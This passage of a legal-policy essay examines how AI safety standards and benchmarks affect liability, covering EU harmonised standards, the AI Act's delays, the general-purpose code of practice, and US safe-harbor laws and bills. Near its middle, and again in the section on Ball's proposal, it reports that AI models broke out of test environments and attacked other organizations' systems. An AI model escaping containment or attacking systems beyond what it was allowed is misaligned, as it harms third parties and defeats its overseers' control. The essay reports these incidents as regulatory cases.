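OpenAI now faces 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against the company on October 14, 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

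In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practiced medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Lacking a license may not be enough to prove negligence. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that an unlicensed practitioner was not negligent merely for lacking a license, though a California court need not follow that decision.

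No appeals court appears to have ruled yet on what passing an AI safety benchmark proves.

### How standards protect companies in practice

A standard can protect a company even where the law gives it no special status. Because jurors may trust an official-looking document more than they should, judges sometimes exclude a standard or tell the jury that it is not binding. These precautions reflect what judges expect of jurors, and verdicts rarely show how much weight a jury actually gave a standard. The juries in *Osorio* and *Benavides* did not clear the manufacturer.

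There is better evidence that compliance protects companies from punitive damages, which usually require something worse than ordinary carelessness. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts generally reject these damages when the company complied with relevant standards. In a 2015 case about a forklift that met industry and workplace standards, a federal judge in Georgia dismissed the claim for punitive damages before trial. This protection can be worth a lot, since punitive damages made up over four-fifths of the award against Tesla.

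Most viable injury claims settle, and a standard can reduce the amount paid. Suppose the damages would be $10 million and both sides think the victim has a 60% chance of winning. Ignoring legal costs, the claim is worth about $6 million. If a passing benchmark score reduces the chance to 40%, the claim is worth about $4 million, and the company saves $2 million without any court ruling on the benchmark. Some victims may not find a lawyer willing to take the weaker case.

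The evidence for this effect is thin because settlements are often confidential. In September 2026, Tesla settled a suit over another fatal Autopilot crash after the judge cleared the way for a jury trial. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that the company has settled many similar cases, but outsiders cannot tell whether any standard affected how much Tesla paid. Confidential settlements also deprive the public of the evidence about precautions that a trial would produce.

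Insurers can encourage compliance by charging less or by refusing to cover firms that do not comply, as fire insurers did with the National Electrical Code. For AI, most of the evidence is by analogy. Kierans and colleagues cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that good records of safety management could reduce a nuclear operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. That research did not measure what AI companies pay for insurance.

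Customers can also make a voluntary standard hard to avoid by requiring it in their contracts. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, suits this because an auditor can certify that a company meets it. Hurwitz and Lu expect both insurance and procurement to give AI standards more influence, but they measure neither effect. If large customers start to demand certification, companies will have a commercial reason to defend an easy standard, even in states where meeting it would help them little in court.

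## Standards as presumed compliance in Europe since 1985

European product law gives some private standards more weight than American courts usually do. A European standards body writes a harmonised standard at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that meets it also meets the legal requirements it covers. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity.

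Before 1985, the European Community tried to write technical details into its laws, and a single law could take years because every government had to agree on them. That year it adopted what became known as the New Approach, in which legislators set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards bodies. For example, the law requires that toys for very young children have no parts they could choke on. A standard describes a small metal cylinder, and a toy fails if one of its loose parts fits inside.

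### From request to presumption

The European Commission set out the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks one or more of the three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) for standards on particular parts of a law.
2. A committee of experts drafts the standard by consensus, much as American committees do. National standards bodies appoint the experts. Commission officials can attend and advise, but they have no vote. Outsiders can comment on the draft during a public enquiry.
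3. The Commission assesses the finished standard. It checks, for example, whether the standard matches the law and whether other people could repeat its tests and get the same result.
4. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. Before this step the standard has no legal effect.
5. Companies that follow the standard get the presumption of conformity.

A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard after its citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

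The presumption is rebuttable, and it mainly places the burden of proof on regulators. An authority that thinks a product is dangerous can still act, but it has to show what is wrong. Companies may also prove compliance without following the standard, although Hurwitz and Lu think only a formally adopted standard gives them real assurance. Some product laws also let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards assess its own product instead of paying an outside body to do so.

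The European system therefore gives companies a legal benefit for meeting standards that they help to write. But the Commission can refuse or withdraw that benefit, a power that American law did not give any public authority over the table saw standard. The Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that fits the law, however, so it can reject a weak draft but not rewrite it.

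### *James Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org*

The EU's Court of Justice has twice had to decide the legal status of harmonised standards. The first case arose from a youth center in Dublin that James Elliott Construction built on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The builder paid for repairs costing more than €1.5 million and sued its supplier. A harmonised standard covered this type of stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how much the standard mattered to the dispute.

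In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, so the Court can interpret it even though a private body wrote it. The Court also held that the presumption did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was of merchantable quality under Irish sales law. A supplier could therefore be liable to a customer even if its product benefited from the presumption.

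The second case was about who may read the standards. Standards bodies sell their documents and claim copyright in them. In 2018 two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, and the EU's lower court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice reversed the lower court's ruling. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people should be able to read the rules that affect them. It did not decide whether copyright can protect standards.

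The Commission reads this ruling narrowly. It argues that the public has no overriding interest in seeing drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because a draft is not yet part of EU law. It also argues that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. This reading is plausible because the Court's reasoning depended on the legal effects of a finished standard. But it means the right to read a standard for free begins only after the committee has made its choices. The public enquiry only partly makes up for this, because it shows outsiders the draft but not who argued for which clause.

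### The AI Act's standards and deadlines

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies the 1985 method to AI. Its strictest product rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. For these, the Act relies on harmonised standards and on conformity assessments, which providers carry out themselves for most of the listed high-risk uses. As Ahern explains in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), the Act does not generally require a public authority to approve these systems before they go on sale. Testing a system in a sandbox, under a regulator's supervision, does not give it a presumption of conformity. Ahern thinks this may make companies prefer the standards.

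Article 40 of the Act gives a presumption of conformity to high-risk systems that meet harmonised standards, and it would do the same for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no cited standard is expected. These specifications also carry a presumption of conformity.

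The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline that the Commission set in its first request, made in May 2023 before the Act was final. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. That October the standards bodies decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). A smaller group can work faster, but it gives fewer people a say in the text.

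The Commission did not write common specifications, its substitute for the standards. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, though it might reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Legislators postponed the rules instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave late standards as one of the main reasons, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

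| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first bans, for example on some kinds of social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement |
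| August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

High-risk systems already on the market before the last two dates are mostly exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

The delay shows a weakness in the European method. A standards committee can postpone the law by failing to produce standards, even if none of its members intends to. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected companies of slowing standards bodies on purpose, but there is no good evidence that this happened here, and the committee's task was hard. The Commission's power to replace a late or weak standard with its own specifications protects the public only if the Commission is prepared to use it, and writing specifications also takes time and expertise.

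As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have cited one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. It describes a quality management system, the procedures and records a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI. The standards bodies adopted it on July 12, and the citation took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Companies that follow the standard are presumed to meet a duty that will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

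EN 18286 covers only how a company manages its work, and a well-managed company can still release a dangerous system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything," but the planned standards on subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity will matter at least as much.

The Commission has shown that it can turn down an unsuitable standard. It considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international AI management standard that auditors already certify companies against, could satisfy the same duty. It concluded that "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act and that their management systems have different aims, so certification gives companies no presumption of conformity.

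### Who writes the AI standards

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, whose choices are partly political. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that the committee has to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. For instance, someone has to decide how much more often a hiring system may wrongly reject women than men, and that decision can't be made on engineering grounds alone.

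In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and that civil society groups supplied 9%. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures because the official list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Anyone counting has to find the employers from other sources and decide how to classify people with several roles. A count of members also doesn't measure how much influence they have.

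However, the committee's own group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

The two results cannot both be right if they describe the same people in the same categories, because the shares would add up to more than 100%. They may differ because the first counts self-employed consultants as consultancies and the second counts them as independents. People who answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness may also differ from those who ignore it. The Commission gave no response rate and said it held no official statistics of its own. The campaign group's count is probably the better guide to how many members have commercial ties, but neither source is conclusive.

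The Commission also defends industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes engineering expertise and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It pays four organizations a total of about €4.2 million a year to represent other interests in standards work of all kinds. One of them, which represents small businesses, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. The consumer organization has experts in every working group, while the environmental one mostly observes. These organizations still struggle with the length and cost of the work.

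By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a majority of seats would show only that companies had an opportunity for capture. Proving capture would require evidence of who asked for which change. That evidence is hard to get because the committee's rules keep working documents confidential and forbid experts to reveal who said what. Even the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the trade union confederation ETUC helps publish so that more people can follow the work, refers readers to their national standards body for details.

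Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about this secrecy. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on November 25 without finding maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, the Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which nevertheless called for more openness.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

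The Commission's 2025 request for standards covers only high-risk systems. Until harmonised standards exist, companies that provide general-purpose models can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission published the final code in July 2025.

Companies had less formal control over the code than they have over most standards. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs to write it. Nearly 1,000 people and organizations took part, but model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, complained in April 2025 that civil society groups had far less opportunity to discuss the text.

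Some changes between drafts suited the companies. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that providers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks they might consider. The final code names four risks that these companies must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the AI
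- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Companies must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The code requires them to have outside evaluators test a model unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they searched and could not find anyone qualified. Companies set their own limits on acceptable risk, but must justify them to the Commission.

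The timing of these changes does not prove that lobbying caused them. The chairs may have thought that discrimination fitted badly with rules about the dangers of unusually capable models. The companies also did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. About two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed by early August 2025.

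Much of the EU's General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice concerns how companies organize their work, and applying it takes judgment. One commitment requires them to decide who owns each risk, who oversees it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a report devoted to interpreting that commitment, with a detailed checklist.

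Signing the code gives a company less protection than meeting a harmonised standard. The 2026 regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they give no presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal act and so give it general validity across the EU. Five months earlier, the Ombudsman had opened an inquiry into, among other things, how the Commission was deciding whether to use that power, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*.

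The first serious test of these rules came soon after the Commission gained enforcement powers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had attacked three organizations during testing. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by the middle of that month lawyers were already disputing whether the Act covered this conduct.

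Their doubt comes from the Act's exemption for research. Both incidents happened during tests, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. On December 6, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Commission questioned both companies even though they had signed the code.

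### What presumed conformity means for an injured person

The presumption of conformity concerns whether a product meets regulatory requirements, while a separate law, the Product Liability Directive, governs whether a manufacturer must compensate someone its product injures. The first version dates from 1985, like the New Approach, and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful. Lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software, but a new version expressly includes software and AI systems, and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026.

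Suppose that software for setting insulin doses meets every relevant harmonised standard and still recommends a dangerous dose. A regulator must start by presuming that the software complies with the AI Act. Compliance may also help the manufacturer in court, but an injured patient can still win compensation by proving that the software was defective and caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider safety requirements along with other circumstances, such as how people can be expected to use the product.

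Violating a mandatory safety requirement has a stronger effect. If the patient shows that the software violated one meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes that the software was defective, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. Failing to meet a harmonised standard is not enough to create this presumption of defectiveness, because the standard is voluntary and the manufacturer may have complied with the law in another way. Meeting the standard can still help the manufacturer indirectly, because the presumption of conformity makes a violation harder for the patient to show.

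The directive does include one compliance defense, which frees a manufacturer from liability if the defect resulted from obeying legal requirements. A manufacturer might cite *James Elliott* to argue that a harmonised standard, as part of EU law, is such a requirement. That argument is probably weak, because the law does not require manufacturers to follow the standard.

Other rules in the directive make it harder for a company to rely on a passing test as a defense. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include unpublished test results, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

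The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination by itself. A job applicant rejected by a biased AI system would have to sue under other laws, which vary between countries. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal for common rules on fault-based claims over AI. The quality of the standards will matter more for many of the high-risk uses in the AI Act, because the people affected cannot rely on product liability if the standards are weak.

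## Safe-harbor laws and bills in the United States since 2018

American courts have mostly refused to let a company win a lawsuit just by showing that it followed a standard. A legislature can change that rule, and since 2018 several have done so or tried to. They began with data security and moved on to AI, where the strongest protections have so far appeared only in bills.

### Ohio's data-security defense

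When hackers steal a company's customer records, the customers may sue it for careless security. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives the company an affirmative defense if it had a written security program that reasonably conformed to a framework named in the act. These frameworks include several NIST publications, the international ISO/IEC 27000 standards, and a list of controls from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. A shop that takes payment cards can also use the card companies' own security standard, but only alongside another framework on the list.

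The defense blocks tort claims, such as negligence, but not breach-of-contract claims. Supporters wanted to reward companies for better security without imposing a legal minimum. The act, which is still in force, sets lower requirements for small businesses than for large ones. Utah and Iowa later passed similar laws, and Connecticut passed a weaker one that blocks only punitive damages.

This is a strong reward, but the risk of capture is modest. The shops and clinics that might use the defense have little say in what NIST writes, and the act gives companies a year to conform to each new edition of a framework rather than freezing one edition in place. It is hard to tell whether the act has made anyone's data safer, since the defense appears to have decided few, if any, reported cases.

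### AI laws in Colorado, Texas and California

Colorado used the same method in its 2024 AI act. The act required developers and business users of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes two protections. A court would have to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it met certain duties in the act, such as giving its business customers the documents they needed to assess a system's impact. A company could also use an affirmative defense if it followed a recognized framework for managing AI risk and took steps to find and correct its violations.

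According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, the qualifying frameworks would have been the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework together with ISO/IEC 42001, any recognized framework at least as strict as the act, and any other framework the state's attorney general chose. Both protections applied only when the attorney general enforced the act, so a defendant could not have used either one against a rejected job applicant who sued under a civil rights law.

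The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and on May 14 the governor signed a replacement, as Morrison Foerster (2026) reported. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it mainly requires businesses to tell people when a computer helps make an important decision about them, to let them correct wrong data, and to offer a human review if the decision goes against them. It does not include the earlier act's duty of reasonable care or framework defense.

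Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the loss of the defense matters less than it might seem, because the new duties are clearer. This weakens the argument that safe harbors are needed to make the law predictable, since a legislature can also do that by stating its requirements plainly. The new law still gives companies some protection. Until 2030, they can avoid a fine by fixing a violation within 60 days, and developers are liable only for uses such as those they intended, advertised or agreed to.

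Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, bans building or deploying AI with the intent to do certain things, such as inciting self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation, for example through adversarial testing. Discovering the violation through an internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's supplement on generative AI or another recognized framework.

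The NIST supplement contains more than 200 optional suggestions, so it is unclear what would count as substantial compliance. The defense may also matter less than it appears to, because a company usually knows its own intent without running a test. The defense does not cover negligence claims by injured people.

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, gives companies no protection from lawsuits. It requires the largest developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. Each framework must describe, among other things, how the developer approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices." The law does not say who decides when the industry has reached a consensus. This does little harm for now, because developers get no legal benefit from following such practices. But a later legislature could add legal protection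 for developers that follow them, and the phrase would then let the largest companies set the condition for their own protection.

Connecticut took a different approach in 2026. Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that an employer there cannot defend against a discrimination claim by blaming its software, but a court may treat testing for bias as a mitigating factor. This gives employers a reason to test, although testing is not a complete defense.

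### Ball's private regulators

The policy researcher Dean Ball wanted a much broader bargain for developers of the most advanced AI. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have the necessary technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies, which sets safety standards and audits the developer once a year.
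3. A certified developer is immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses this immunity if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdraws its certificate.

The immunity would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. If a model escaped during testing and attacked other companies' systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the victims could still sue. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

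Ball mainly argues that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, but if AI becomes part of nearly everything people do, its developers could end up paying for nearly everything that goes wrong. Juries with no special knowledge would also write the first safety rules, case by case, and lawyers would tend to sue the richest company involved. The Chinese agent Manus, for example, used models from both Alibaba and Anthropic. If such an agent caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target for an American lawsuit even if it had done little wrong.

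The comparison with telephones is incomplete. A phone company can do little to stop callers from lying, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse some requests and can often monitor how people use it. Ball lists both kinds of safeguard among those a private regulator might require. The disagreement is over whether a jury or a licensed body should decide when a developer has done enough.

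Ball also notes that victims receive only about half of the money that tort cases pay out, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for people injured by vaccines. But that program pays victims from a fund, which Ball's proposal lacks. The figures are a better argument for replacing lawsuits with another form of compensation than for simply removing them.

Competition among private regulators could lead developers to choose the most lenient one. Ball responds that a careful company would avoid a lax regulator, because if the commission revoked that regulator's license, every developer it had certified would lose its immunity. This threat works best when developers are spread among several regulators. If all the big developers used the same regulator, revoking its license would remove immunity from most of the industry at once, and the commission might hesitate to do it.

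Ball offers softer versions, such as a presumption of reasonable care, or immunity only for smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Ball took much of the idea from *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *Regulatory Markets* would require companies to choose a regulator, but Ball makes the choice voluntary, so the proposal needs a reward to attract them.

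### California's SB 813

California legislators considered a similar plan but reduced its reward for certification until very little was left. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official summary of each version. The bill originally changed how long occupational therapists must keep records. In 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, rewrote it to have the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" that would certify AI models. If a model was certified when it injured someone, its developer would have an affirmative defense.

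The law firm Pillsbury described this as a powerful shield that would fail only if the developer had committed intentional misconduct. In favor of the bill, it argued that certification would reduce legal uncertainty and encourage responsible innovation without direct government mandates.

The next version replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A later one dropped the presumption too and renamed the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026. It gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how an IVO can qualify. No company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under a standard from the state's scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action."

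That is close to the rule Holmes stated in 1903, but it may still help developers. Even in strict liability cases, where California restricts evidence of industry custom, a developer could argue that the new law entitles it to tell the jury about its audit. The clause also refers to the fact of the audit, not its result, so a jury might give a developer credit for hiring an auditor, although an injured person could point out what the auditor found.

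The industry takes part in the scheme but does not control it. The state agency must consider existing standards, including those from AI developers, and must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies. It may charge the companies it assesses if the fee does not depend on the result. That rule bars payment for a favorable result, but an IVO, like a credit-rating agency, still has a reason to be lenient because the companies it assesses are its customers.

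Connecticut may be trying something similar. In May 2026 its legislature passed HB 5222, which would create a voluntary pilot program for IVOs, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*.

### Ohio's HB 628

California removed the presumption from its IVO plan, but the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, from the 2025–26 session, would create an unusually strong one. As introduced, the bill would have the attorney general license IVOs to check AI systems for particular risks. If a verified system injured someone through one of those risks, the court would have to presume that the company was not liable.

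The injured person could overcome the presumption only with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" test used in most civil cases. The evidence would have to show that the company caused the injury through one of a few listed kinds of conduct. These include reckless or intentional misconduct, misleading the IVO, failing to tell it about known problems, and ignoring its instructions, but not ordinary carelessness.

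Suppose an IVO verifies a hospital's dosing software, and the developer then carelessly skips a check that any competent engineer would have run. A patient receives the wrong dose and proves all this at trial. The patient would probably still lose unless the IVO had required the check or the jury found the omission reckless, so the bill's presumption would work much like an immunity in such a case.

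The bill has stronger safeguards for the test itself. An IVO would have to show its independence from the AI industry, and members of the state's advisory council could not work for AI companies or own shares in them except through funds. An IVO could update its methods as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would have six months to reject the change. The attorney general would have to revoke an IVO's license if its methods became obsolete or if a system it had verified caused the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent, though the IVO might get a chance to fix the problem first. But the presumption depends on whether the system was verified when the injury happened, so revoking the license later would not help people already hurt.

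### The RISE Act and "industry peers"

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to protect developers whose AI products are used by doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals. If a radiologist's AI software missed a tumor, for example, the patient could sue the radiologist but usually not the developer. The bill (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025) would make the developer immune from civil liability for such errors unless it had been reckless or had committed willful misconduct. It would override state law but still allow claims for fraud.

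To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model specification and tell professionals about the product's known limitations. It would also have to publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the product. The bill requires the card to be "consistent with industry standards" and at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers."

Developers would therefore set the condition for immunity through their own practice, much as Pennsylvania's railroads did under *Titus*. If every developer stopped reporting a kind of test, none would fall behind its peers. A company that published an excellent model card could also push its rivals to match it, but that would depend on whether a court compared a developer with its best competitor, its worst or the average. The bill does not specify which.

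A developer could also report a high error rate honestly in its model card and remain immune. After discovering a serious new kind of failure, it would have 30 days to update its documents, and a patient injured during that time would normally have no claim against it. Because the 30 days would start only on discovery, a developer that looked less hard for failures would have less to disclose. Ohio's bill has a similar weakness, because it penalizes companies for concealing known problems but not for failing to look for them.

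According to the bill's findings, uncertainty about liability discourages professionals from adopting useful AI, and professionals need better information about what it can do. Both points are reasonable. The bill's protection is narrower than a general immunity because a doctor can check an AI system's advice in a way that a member of the public often cannot. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Congress had not passed it by December 1, 2025, the date it was meant to take effect.

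### SB 3444 and the reversal in Illinois

Illinois considered a bill that offered developers the strongest protection and set the weakest test for receiving it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or over $100 million of computing to train. It would have protected their developers from liability for "critical harms," meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI that acted largely on its own and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

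A developer would have been immune if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report on its test results. It would also have had to follow the protocol before releasing the model. The developer would have written the protocol, chosen the tests and set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities itself. It could have redacted trade secrets from both documents. It would not have had to publish anything new for a new model unless it reasonably foresaw that the model would be materially different from one it had already evaluated.

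A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's requirements for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency test its models. Those routes involved more outside scrutiny but were optional.

The thresholds had the strange effect of making developers harder to sue over larger harms. If a developer's carelessness helped a terrorist build a chemical weapon that seriously injured 99 people, the victims could sue for negligence as usual, but if it injured 100, none of them could win without proving recklessness or intent. Ball's softer version instead protected developers only below a threshold.

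OpenAI testified for the bill, arguing that differing state laws could create "friction without meaningfully improving safety" but could be useful if they led toward a common federal system (PPC Land, 2026). Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state policy told Fortune (2026) that good transparency laws should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, argued that companies need the threat of lawsuits to make them worry about catastrophic risks.

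The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, said in April that sweeping liability relief was highly unlikely to survive. An advocacy group that opposed the bill said 90% of the people it polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as the group described it, did not mention that companies would have to meet conditions to be exempt.

In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbor. It said it had backed SB 3444 for other reasons and had been silent about the safe harbor, a silence that some people took as an endorsement. This explanation is hard to accept in full, because the safe harbor was the bill's central provision and, as Transformer noted, Cunningham had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI." On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee after it missed a deadline, according to the Illinois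 General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the episode is evidence that a company tried to move policy in its own interest, but not of capture, because the attempt failed. Rival companies and advocacy groups opposed the shield, and public opinion was against it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and, unlike the laws in California and New York, to undergo an independent audit every year. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that the companies must publish the audit results and that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a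 first violation and $3 million for later ones.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditors will check whether each company has complied with its own standards. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily. Capitol News Illinois reports that legislators added an amendment saying that the law does not create a private right to sue. The amendment does not appear to block ordinary negligence claims, however, so an injured person could still argue that a company's framework was too weak.

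### How a shield changes the incentive to take care

An invented example shows why the form of protection matters. An AI company can buy an extra precaution for $2 million a year, which would reduce what it expects to pay people injured by its product from $10 million a year to $4 million. The precaution is worthwhile under the Hand formula because it costs $2 million and prevents $6 million in harm.

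Suppose the company has passed a safety test that does not require this precaution. If passing creates a presumption of reasonable care, the company pays damages only if an injured person rebuts that presumption.

| Legal effect of passing | Expected payments without the precaution | Expected payments with it | Saving from the precaution | Does the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million | Yes |
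| Presumption, rebutted 40% of the time | $4 million | $1.6 million | $2.4 million | Yes |
| Presumption, rebutted 30% of the time | $3 million | $1.2 million | $1.8 million | No |
| Immunity | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |

The company buys the precaution only if injured people rebut the presumption more than a third of the time, because a third of $6 million is $2 million. Two laws with the same wording could therefore have opposite effects if courts applied them differently. Under Ohio's HB 628, injured people would probably rarely rebut the presumption, because the bill allows few grounds for rebuttal and sets a demanding standard of proof.

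The example assumes that skipping the precaution does not make the presumption easier to rebut, but in practice it might. If injured people succeeded 40% of the time against companies that skipped the precaution and 20% of the time against those that bought it, buying it would cut expected payments from $4 million to $0.8 million, a saving large enough to justify the purchase. This is a good reason to let carelessness rebut a presumption.

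The example also leaves out reputation. Even an immune company may buy the precaution to avoid bad publicity or keep its customers. The example also assumes that lawsuits work well without a shield, but they often do not. Some injured people never sue, and a company cannot pay damages that exceed everything it owns. For catastrophic risks, a good test before release could prevent more harm than the threat of a lawsuit afterward.

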